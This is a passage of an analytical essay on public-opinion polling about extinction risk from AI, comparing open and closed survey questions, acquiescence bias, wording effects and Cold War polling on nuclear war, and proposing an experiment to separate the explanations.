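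The mean is particularly misleading here because a minority who gave very high numbers pulled it up. More than half of people would give an answer below 26%, so a headline that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would wrongly suggest that this is a typical answer.

Even the median of 15% is three times the 5% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts a few months later for the next 100 years. This may be because people who rarely work with small probabilities are more inclined to write 10, 20 or 50. It seems unlikely that the public reached the higher figure by studying the risk.

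### Agreement with a statement

In the same June survey, participants read the Center for AI Safety's newly released statement, which calls for the world to give priority to reducing the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Rethink Priorities estimates that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority supported it in every age group.

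People who agree with this statement want something done about the risk, but they don't necessarily think it is large. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction can reasonably want governments to reduce it, since few other dangers could kill everyone. People can also agree without worrying much about AI. In the same survey, 68% said they worried at most a little in their daily lives about its negative effects.

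Agree-or-disagree questions are also the most open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Rethink Priorities randomised whether the agreeing or disagreeing options came first, which controls for the order of the options but not for acquiescence, because everyone read the same statement. A test for acquiescence, like the one with opposite statements about crime, would show half the sample a statement that the risk of extinction from AI is too small to be a global priority.

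Krosnick's average effect of about ten points gives a rough idea of what such a test might show. If ten of the 59 points came from people who really disagreed but agreed out of acquiescence, the true split would be 49% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. More people would still agree than disagree, but those who agreed would no longer be a majority.

Questions about whether something is important have a similar problem. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents would have found it hard to call human control unimportant, whatever they thought of the danger. Their answers also don't show whether they fear extinction, unfair decisions by computers or something else.

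Concern scales are less prone to acquiescence, but people may still hesitate to dismiss a danger that the pollster seems to take seriously, and they can easily avoid doing so by answering "somewhat concerned." YouGov's phrase "if at all" makes it a little easier to say they aren't concerned.

Pollsters can reduce the problem further by stating both sides. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", so neither answer meant agreeing with the pollster. Asking for a percentage also avoids acquiescence, although the June survey shows that this has other problems.

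### A list of 20 harms

Some pollsters list rogue AI alongside more ordinary dangers so that people can compare them. Anthropic (2026) did this in the first Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. YouGov collected the answers online between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic weighted them to match the population. Participants saw 20 possible AI harms, marked each one that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher as worried.

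Of the people asked, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Between 25% and 50% worried about each of the other harms, so the share who worried about AI "going rogue" was somewhere in that range. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about this.

Quinnipiac found the same order when it asked people to choose. About 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about it but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater danger. Some of them may have been thinking of people using AI to cause a catastrophe, and others may have feared both dangers but feared people slightly more.

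So people can be concerned about AI and survival without fearing a takeover. An AI that goes rogue might also do something far less serious than end humanity, such as delete a company's files. If Anthropic had listed extinction separately, fewer people might have marked it than marked "going rogue".

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users allow a rough comparison with open answers. Jobs and the economy came up in 22.3% of the interviews, about a third of the share who worried about job loss when shown the list. Existential risk came up in 6.7%, about a seventh to a quarter of the share who worried about AI "going rogue". The list seems to have made people more likely to report every worry, with at least as large a proportional increase for rogue AI as for jobs.

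The list can't explain the whole difference, though, because the interviewees were not a sample of the American public. In the American survey, the 6% of people who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about each of the 20 harms. If Claude users resemble them, they would have been less worried than the public whichever way the question was asked.

A list like this makes comparisons between dangers fairer, but it also makes agreement easy. A mild worry counted as much as a severe one, and people could mark as many harms as they liked, whereas YouGov's list of extinction causes allowed only three. The order of the harms is therefore more informative than the percentages.

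### How much depends on wording

Which answers pollsters count as agreement can change a result by dozens of percentage points. The table shows the same answers counted strictly and generously.

| Survey | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% very concerned | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 17% almost certain | 63% at least a moderate risk |
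| YouGov, June 2025 | 16% very concerned | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 50% see a chance of about 15% or more | 87% see a chance above zero |

The generous count is 27 to 46 points higher than the strict one, while YouGov's figure for people who were very or somewhat concerned varied by only ten points between April 2023 and June 2025. A reader who compared one pollster's generous count with another's strict count could easily mistake the difference for a dramatic change in public opinion.

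Wording can matter nearly as much. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of 1,001 people from 18 to 21 July 2023, in which three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In other YouGov surveys that year, 46% in April and 43% in November were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.

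Concern was almost the same before and after July, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points. It is much easier to believe that something could eventually pose a threat than to be concerned that it will kill everyone. In the July survey, 86% also believed that AI could accidentally cause "a catastrophic event", a phrase that covers anything from a major power cut to the end of humanity.

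## Why prompted and unprompted answers differ

Many people say they are concerned about human extinction when a pollster mentions it, but don't bring it up when they describe their worries about AI in their own words. The best-supported reason is that they consider other dangers more pressing. But some probably don't think of extinction until someone names it, and others may form their view only when asked. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would show how common each reason is.

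The table lists five explanations and a result that each one predicts.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The idea doesn't come to mind but seems plausible once named | People who had not thought of extinction say it concerns them, and still say so weeks later |
| It comes to mind, but other worries rank higher | People place extinction below other dangers even just after reading about it |
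| People hold it back because it sounds silly | More people mention it when told that far-fetched worries are welcome |
| The closed question creates the opinion | Answers change when pollsters reverse the statement, change the scale or ask again later |
| People express it in other words | People who write "losing control" turn out to mean extinction when asked |

### Not thinking of it

If people leave out a danger only because it doesn't come to mind, showing them a list that includes it should reveal their concern. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this with a survey about language technology, the branch of AI that includes chatbots. The survey reached 200 people through social media and mailing lists, about 41% of them professionals or advanced users.

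Participants first wrote down any ethical concerns they had. They then rated how much they worried about problems that often appear in research papers, such as bias, privacy, misuse, misinformation and environmental impact. Finally, they could add any further concerns or comments.

The last question asked for concerns that the survey hadn't mentioned, so people had little reason to repeat one from the list. In response, 135 people added nothing. Of the 65 who wrote something, only two returned to a subject on the list, one to environmental impact and the other to misuse. These answers are therefore weak evidence that the list reminded hardly anyone of a worry they had forgotten.

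Comparing people's ratings with their first answers would be a better test. If many people who left privacy out of their first answer then said it worried them a lot, the list must have either reminded them of a worry or created one. Karamolegkou and colleagues report average ratings but not this comparison. They planned to release the individual answers, which would let someone else make it.

The survey suggests that a first answer often leaves things out. Up to 63 people, nearly a third, wrote about something new when given a second chance, although some may have written a comment rather than a concern. Extinction wasn't on the list, so the survey can't show how naming it would have affected people's answers.

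In the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, which is more directly relevant, many people added AI to their list of extinction causes or moved it up after one news item. We would expect this if people find the idea plausible but rarely think of it, although the news items also gave arguments that may have persuaded them.

Autumn 2026 offers another chance to test this explanation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered mainstream conversation. If people used to leave extinction out because they didn't think of it, they should now mention it more often. The Observatory's rise to 34% fits this prediction, but it comes from a question that already mentions extinction. Pew or Anthropic could learn more by repeating their open questions about AI.

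### Ranking other worries higher

Researchers can rule out forgetting by reminding people of extinction and then asking them to compare it with other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

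In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. They considered existential harms less likely than present ones, and AI less capable of causing them. This was true even of people who had just read the headlines about threats to humanity. Those people can't have forgotten the danger, so something else must explain why they rated it below problems such as misinformation and job losses.

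In the first and third experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. The second experiment found a possible fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the perceived impact of those harms, but the third, larger experiment found no fall. People can evidently become more worried about extinction without worrying less about their jobs, so they may still name their jobs if they have room for only one worry.

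Hoes and Gilardi used only closed ratings, so their results don't show what people would have written themselves. Asking about the next ten years also favored present harms over extinction, because many people who fear extinction expect it later. Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present harms, which is puzzling because few people can think misinformation would be as bad as the end of humanity. Participants may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious, or found extinction too unlikely to imagine properly.

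*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison more directly by testing 18 campaign messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages, and so saw a message about existential risk about ten times on average.

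Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes, and jobs had the highest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Again, participants preferred other subjects even though extinction was among the themes they were shown.

But people can worry about a danger without being moved to act by a message about it. Someone might fear extinction but doubt that a petition could prevent it. The scores are also relative, so people may have found the messages about existential risk persuasive, but less so than the others. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average, as happened with mental health. Some people who feared mass death may have chosen the messages about weapons instead.

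Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

The reasons people give also suggest that ranking is part of the explanation. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a 2023 survey of 1,101 Americans recruited through Prolific. Respondents said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then explained why. Rethink Priorities coded the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

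| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 11% of the whole sample disagreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority and said that other problems mattered more, while about 7% disagreed and said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Many who thought AI wasn't a threat yet seemed to see this as reason enough not to worry about it now, so they would have little reason to bring up extinction themselves.

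The statement's wording probably raised the 36% figure, because listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war encourages people to compare them. The answers that most need explaining also come from a different group, people who say extinction concerns them but don't bring it up. Still, among those who disagreed, the younger half were more likely to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of the older half). Many of these answers mentioned climate change, which may help explain why young adults were the most likely to reject the statement in Rethink Priorities' earlier survey.

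### Fear of looking silly

Fewer people named AI in Rethink Priorities' British survey than picked it from YouGov's list. Rethink Priorities suggested that embarrassment might be part of the reason, since the list showed people that AI was an acceptable answer. It called this idea speculative and did not test it, and nobody else seems to have done so either.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Participants in the British survey typed their answers online, with no interviewer to react to them. The answer categories, which Rethink Priorities drew partly from a pilot study, included alien invasions and the judgment of God. Many people in the Civiqs survey mentioned *Terminator* and similar stories. So at least some people are willing to give answers that others might laugh at.

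On the other hand, some people ridicule the idea. In the survey on the Center for AI Safety's statement, one person thought its supporters watched too many science fiction films, and another dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales". Someone who expects this reaction might well keep quiet. But only about ten of the 342 people who disagreed mentioned science fiction, and they were explaining why they weren't worried, so we can't tell from their answers how many worried people hid their fear.

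### Opinions formed on the spot

A closed question can create an opinion if people agree out of politeness or pick an answer because they have to give one. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one proposed reason people acquiesce, which is that they don't like to contradict a questionnaire that seems authoritative. But Krosnick puts the average effect of acquiescence at about ten percentage points, which is far too small to turn a single-digit share into a majority.

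Nobody seems to have published an experiment that reverses a statement about AI and extinction to measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Guessing is easier to study because people who guess should be more likely to change their answer when the scale changes or when someone asks again.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5% to 25%.

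People who used the buttons gave much lower estimates. The pollsters suspect that buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. Only a few minutes passed between the two answers, so many of the people who gave the same answer may just have remembered what they had said.

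One of the eleven arguments, included only as a control, said that AI might contribute substantially to making music, which has nothing to do with extinction. Participants still rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the three worst at raising estimates. One person found an argument quite convincing and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some participants' estimates clearly didn't reflect a settled belief.

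But people may hold a real opinion and still make up the number. In the experiment that gave people the odds of other rare events, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI fell sharply. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which had mattered more. One reader suggested that some people consistently think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and express this as 1% or one in a million depending on how the question is put. Even specialists find such numbers difficult. Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

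This is less of a problem for polls that ask how concerned people are. A person who can't choose between 1% and 15% may still sincerely feel somewhat concerned. Pollsters can offer a "don't know" option to help distinguish sincere concern from a guess. Rethink Priorities did so in its 2023 survey, and people who chose "don't know" or the neutral option often explained that they knew little about AI. Many of those who agreed only repeated that AI was risky. This could mean they had no real opinion, but people often struggle to explain opinions they hold. Rethink Priorities also didn't formally analyse these answers.

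Some people's estimates of AI existential risk are provisional. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people at Harvard in March 2026 answered the same question before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. Before the event, people who had heard a little about the subject gave similar estimates to those who had heard a great deal. Afterwards, 60% of the 15 people who had heard a little raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs. The less familiar group also became more confident in their answers.

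Newcomers' first answers therefore seem sincere but easily changed, at least among people who chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker. Neither AI Impacts nor the Harvard organisers asked people again weeks later, when memory and the pressure of the moment would have mattered less.

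### Saying it in other words

Some people may fear extinction but write about "losing control". In the survey on language technology, many participants feared losing control of AI models. One wondered whether the models might "become hostile towards humanity", and another whether people might one day be unable to shut them down. Karamolegkou and colleagues put such fears, including AI dominance, under "Miscellaneous", along with worries about transparency and the value of qualifications, so readers can't find these fears from the category names alone.

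But people also use similar words to mean something different. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, politically engaged people who used AI a lot saw it as part of a wider loss of control, and their remarks were about the economy. One person from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only dollar signs and wanted to put AI into everything. Someone who feels powerless in this way might tell a pollster that people are losing control without having machines in mind.

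Two surveys from June 2025 show roughly how much of the difference between prompted and unprompted answers could come from wording. In Pew's survey, 17% of the people who rated AI's risks as high mentioned control or takeover. In a YouGov poll, 43% of American adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. Even if every answer about control meant extinction, and people who didn't rate the risks as high would have mentioned it just as often, the gap would still be 26 points. Pew's other categories may include a few more such answers, but hardly enough to close the gap.

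### Explanations that overlap

All five explanations can be true of different people, and some can be true of the same person. One person might write "losing control" because "extinction" sounds silly. Another might consider job losses more urgent and also be a little embarrassed about fearing extinction, and either reason would be enough to leave it out. However, someone who didn't think of extinction can't also have decided to leave it out.

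We can't tell from the present data whether people leave AI out of their own answers because they forget it or because they are embarrassed to name it. A list both reminds people of AI and shows them that it is a respectable answer, so the higher figure on YouGov's list fits either explanation. That figure could also include people who had no third cause in mind and ticked whatever looked reasonable.

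On the day of a survey, an opinion that someone finds plausible once they hear it looks the same as one they make up to answer the question. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the two differ partly in degree, because people assemble many of their answers from whatever is on their mind. The important difference is whether they would give a similar answer later.

The effect of ranking is easier to identify, because people placed extinction below other dangers even after researchers reminded them of it. The two surveys of AI researchers also suggest that ranking matters, though different people answered them. The experiments don't show how many people think of extinction without a reminder but choose to write about something else.

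### An experiment to tell them apart

To find out how common each reason is, a researcher could randomly split one sample in two, as Schuman and Presser did. Half would describe in their own words what worries them about AI, and the other half would say how concerned they are that AI could cause human extinction.

After their first answer, people in the open half would keep seeing "Anything else?" until they had nothing to add. Those who rank extinction second or third should mention it then, although a few might need more time to think of it. Anyone who wrote something vague, such as "losing control", would explain what they expected to happen.

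The survey would mention extinction to the open half only after this. It would then ask how concerned they were, whether they had thought of it before that day and whether it had crossed their mind while they were answering. The Harvard survey has useful wording for a related question about how much people had heard or read about the arguments, with answers from "nothing at all" to "expert level". People can hear an argument without thinking about it, so the researcher would need both questions.

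Suppose half of a survey's sample, 1,000 people, get an open question about AI risks. Seventy mention extinction immediately, and another 80 mention it when asked "Anything else?". These 80 probably ranked it below other worries. A further 300 don't mention it but say it concerns them when asked about it directly. Suppose 120 of them say it had crossed their mind. They could explain why they left it out, perhaps because other worries mattered more or because they thought they had already covered it.

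The other 180 say they hadn't thought of it while answering. The researcher could ask them again a month later how concerned they are. If 160 were still concerned, most had probably found the idea plausible once they heard it. If only 60 were, many had probably made up an answer when first asked. Everyone's answers vary somewhat over time, so the researcher should compare any fall with the change among the 70 people who mentioned extinction immediately.

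Researchers could test for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, in the half of the sample given closed questions. After the question about concern, a random half of these people would see the statement that AI could end humanity, and the rest would see the opposite statement. Both groups could answer "no opinion".

Embarrassment needs a separate test, because people who are embarrassed may not admit it. The researcher could add a sentence to some copies of the open question saying that far-fetched worries are welcome. Detecting a rise in mentions from 7% to 10% would take a fairly large sample. For an 80% chance of finding a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

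$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.07 \times 0.93 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

people. Even then, the sentence might lead people to think of far-fetched dangers as well as make them less shy about mentioning them. The question about whether extinction had crossed their mind would help here. If the sentence only reduced shyness, more people would mention extinction, but the share who had thought of it would stay the same.

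Nobody seems to have done all this, which may be partly because of the time and money it takes. Rethink Priorities dropped an open question about extinction from one of its large surveys for that reason. Language models have since made coding answers cheaper, though respondents still need time to write them. More people have also heard of the danger now than in 2025, so an experiment today couldn't show exactly why people left extinction out back then.

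## Whether rare mention means weak concern

One could argue from the open answers that few people are seriously worried about extinction from AI, and that the polls that find concerned majorities are misleading. This argument assumes that people who are seriously worried about a danger mention it when asked what worries them, and that few people mention extinction from AI.

The first premise can't be literally true, since some worried people will always forget a worry or stop typing early. A more reasonable version says that most seriously worried people mention the danger, and the argument then depends on how many "most" is. If $M$ is the share of people who mention a danger, and $m$ is the share of seriously worried people who would mention it, then the share who are seriously worried, $w$, has an upper limit:

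$$w \le \frac{M}{m}$$

Suppose 7% of people mention extinction. If nine in ten seriously worried people mention it, at most about 8% of the population is seriously worried. If only one in five do, the share could be as high as 35%. The open answers can't show which rate is closer to the truth, but research on nuclear war and climate change gives some idea of how often worried people mention a danger.

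### Dangers that people do mention

The premise that rare mention means weak concern holds up best for dangers that dominate the news. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) compares polls from before, during and after the crisis, including Gallup's open question about the most important problem facing the country. Cuba accounted for less than 2% of the answers in August, 24% in late September, as tension grew, and 31% in November.

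The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago also interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November. When interviewers asked what had bothered them or been on their minds most during the previous week, 41% mentioned Cuba. When asked directly about Cuba, 35% said they were very worried. Most of the very worried people may therefore have mentioned Cuba in response to the open question, but the similar percentages don't prove that the same people gave both answers.

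Gallup's figures on war in general support the same conclusion. In July 1961, 63% of answers to its open question about the country's most important problem concerned international relations, and two months later 53% of Americans expected another world war within five years. By April 1963, only 24% expected one, and international relations made up 28% of answers in March 1964. That category covers much besides war, but a widespread fear of war does seem to have shown up in the answers.

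People who mention a problem unprompted also tend to hold stronger views about it. In a November 2009 telephone survey, Yeager and colleagues asked 504 Americans what would be the most serious problem facing the world if nobody did anything to stop it. Among those who wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such problems, 24% named global warming or the environment, compared with 11% of those who wanted less effort. This fits the experiment in which Geer found that answers to open questions mostly reflect the concerns that matter to people.

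A defender of the argument could add that questions about AI worries make it easy to mention extinction, because people are already thinking about AI when they answer, and Anthropic's interviewees could raise as many worries as they liked. Someone who talks at length about fake citations and lost jobs but never mentions extinction probably doesn't worry about it much from day to day.

### Nuclear war in open answers

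During the Cold War, survey researchers faced a similar question about whether rare mention of nuclear war meant weak concern. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined this in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, and the Illinois interviews show how much answers to open and closed questions could differ.

Days after the Cuban missile crisis, about 34% of the worries that people in Illinois named concerned Cuba, but only 2% were about surviving a war. Yet when interviewers asked about particular subjects, 65% said they had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout that week, up from 28% in the spring. Someone who saw only the open answers might think that almost nobody there had feared a nuclear war.

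Coding partly explains the low figure. Most worries about Cuba were coded as "the general situation", and people in that category may well have had war in mind, just as someone who writes that AI will "get out of hand" may be thinking of extinction. The timing probably lowered the figure too. The two governments settled the crisis on 28 October, early in the interviewing period, and 45% of respondents said the Cuban situation had made war less likely, while 28% said more likely.

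Smith takes the low figure more at face value. Only 11.5% of people had changed their behavior because of the crisis, and about 4% had taken any steps for their safety or survival. Thoughts about death were even less common than in the spring. Smith concludes that the public was concerned about nuclear war but not overwhelmed by fear of it. On that reading, the open answers accurately showed that few people dwelt on dying in a war, and the closed answers that most had thought about the bomb.

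The same combination appeared in calmer times. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans in the early 1980s rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. When researchers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people typically reported fear, terror and worry. But they seldom thought about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it beyond supporting a freeze on nuclear weapons.

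Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend rarely worried about it and carried on with normal life, but reported fear when asked. Some acquaintances called this brave and others called it denial, but either way it would be a mistake to infer that the friend considered the cancer trivial.

Some people who said they had a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war may have done little about it because they didn't mean the number seriously. Fiske's comparison of antinuclear activists with other Americans suggests another reason. The activists held only somewhat stronger views. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often, though still for only several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens could help prevent it.

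People may therefore spend little time on a danger because they see no way to reduce it. A parent who worries about AI can stop a child from using a chatbot for homework but can do very little about a superintelligence that nobody can control. The parent might well mention only the homework when asked about AI.

### Questions that leave the danger out

A worried person may also leave out a danger because the question seems to be about something else. In a 2009 internet poll, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned people one of four versions of a question. The table shows the first problem each person named.

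| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

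The first premise, applied to the top row, would imply that almost no Americans were seriously worried about the environment. But the environment is the most common answer in the bottom row. The groups were comparable, so the question's wording must explain nearly all of the difference.

Nuclear weapons never made up more than 3% of answers, even in the versions that asked about the world's future. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, about two thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. The polls are more than 13 years apart, and Russia invaded Ukraine between them, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in concern. But a question that counts one answer per person will miss almost everyone who ranks nuclear weapons second or third.

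Gallup still uses the version in the top row, and in July 2026 it asked Americans for the most important problem "facing this country today" (Gallup, 2026). The table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which runs to September 2026, has no separate line for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", is at 1%, the same as the environment and climate change. The share naming AI is probably about 1% too, although coders may have put some fears about AI under other headings, such as unemployment.

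This figure is very weak evidence about fear of extinction. Few people would describe the end of humanity as a problem facing the United States today, even if they expected it to happen. Gallup's respondents mention climate change just as rarely, yet 52% of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were at least somewhat concerned about it causing human extinction.

The objection is much weaker against questions about AI worries, because they don't limit answers to the country or the present. Surveys like Pew's and Anthropic's are therefore a better basis than Gallup's for arguing that concern about extinction is weak.

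### Whether few people mention extinction

The second premise, that few people mention extinction from AI, is true of the surveys so far, but a small share of the public can still be millions of people. In Pew's survey, 9% of those who rated the risks high gave AI taking over as a reason, which is about 5% of American adults, or roughly 13 million people. Others may have expressed the same fear more vaguely. The largest open surveys also date from 2025, before the warnings of September 2026.

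The figures for jobs give a stronger reason to doubt that few mentions of a takeover mean Americans aren't seriously worried about one. In Pew's survey, only 9% mentioned job loss, the same share as mentioned a takeover. But when Anthropic put AI job losses on a list, 64% said they were worried about them.

Someone who thinks rare mention means weak concern could accept that both worries are weaker than the polls suggest. That is consistent, but it commits them to saying that people aren't seriously worried about most of the dangers of AI, not only extinction. They could instead blame Pew's earlier questions, which covered skills and control but not jobs. They would then be conceding that an open question can miss a serious worry because of the questions before it.

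### Four meanings of concern

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "concern". It can mean believing a danger is possible, thinking it is likely, worrying about it, or ranking it above other matters. Polls about AI give very different results for each of these.

| Meaning | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Believing it possible | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 87% of adults gave extinction from AI by 2100 a chance above zero |
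| Thinking it likely | Jain, May and June 2026 | 27% of registered voters said extinction from AI was likely |
| Feeling worried | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% of adults were very or somewhat concerned, including 16% who were very concerned |
| Ranking it above other matters | Jain, May and June 2026 | 6% of registered voters put AI among their two top issues |

The last figure covers AI in general, so it includes voters who care mainly about jobs or data centres. The share who would put extinction from AI among their top two issues must be lower.

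The poll that Jain describes suggests that voters who think AI will probably end humanity are only slightly more likely than others to put it among their top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of the other voters. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but the difference is clearly much smaller than one would expect.

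A low ranking is therefore very weak evidence of how many people think extinction is likely. It could still mean that the people who think it likely don't hold that belief strongly. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects of AI in their own lives. Some voters may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it, which would give them good reason to put the cost of living first.

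How often people worry about a catastrophe can also be unrelated to whether they expect it. In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) describes a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of American high-school seniors surveyed between 1975 and 1984. The study found no correlation between how often the students worried about nuclear war and whether they expected humanity to perish. Students who often worried tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics. Those who expected humanity to perish were less interested in both and more likely to feel worthless.

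Students who expected the world to end might have given up worrying about it, so an open question about worries would probably find them less easily than students who still worried. Fiske also found that survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, considered nuclear war fairly likely but did not report worrying about it, because they thought they could live through it.

The argument from rare mention works best for the last two meanings. If people could name several worries about AI and didn't name extinction, it probably isn't among the worries they think about most. But this doesn't show that they think extinction is unlikely, or that they would feel no concern if someone raised it. High rates of agreement in polls mislead only readers who take "somewhat concerned" to mean preoccupied with extinction.

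### Fear of new and dreaded hazards

Others might discount the polls by attributing the fear of extinction to a known bias. On this view, people are too afraid of hazards that are new and dreadful, and AI is both. The claim draws on research by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff. In a 1978 study, they and their colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking and nuclear power, on nine qualities. These included how new the risk was, how well science understood it, whether people took it voluntarily, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people could think about it calmly or felt dread.

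The ratings tended to be correlated. In later studies with more hazards, Slovic found that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. One was dread, which covered how uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic a hazard seemed, and the other was unfamiliarity, which covered how new, invisible and poorly understood it seemed. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it, even if it killed few people in a typical year. Experts' risk ratings followed the number of deaths more closely.

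Extinction by AI would presumably score high on both dimensions. But if dread explains why so many people express concern in polls, it seems odd that so few mention extinction in their own words, because a vivid fear should come to mind easily.

The conflict mostly comes from how Slovic and Fischhoff measured dread. They named each hazard and asked people to rate it, much as a closed poll does. Their results show how people react when someone mentions a danger, but don't predict how often people will think of it themselves. Nuclear war, for example, terrified people when researchers brought it up, but most people seldom thought about it.

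People can also dread a danger without picturing it vividly. In Fiske's review, people's descriptions of nuclear war contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content. A typical answer was "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Activists, who thought about nuclear war most, had more concrete images, such as burning buildings and people screaming. Most people probably find it even harder to picture how AI would end humanity, unless they borrow from films.

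Rare mention therefore counts against the idea that the public is preoccupied by dread of AI, but dread could still raise the concern people report in answer to closed questions. To test this, researchers could ask people how concerned they are about several causes of extinction, and how new, dreadful and likely they consider each one. If people were more concerned about AI than about a more familiar danger they considered equally likely, novelty or dread might explain the difference.

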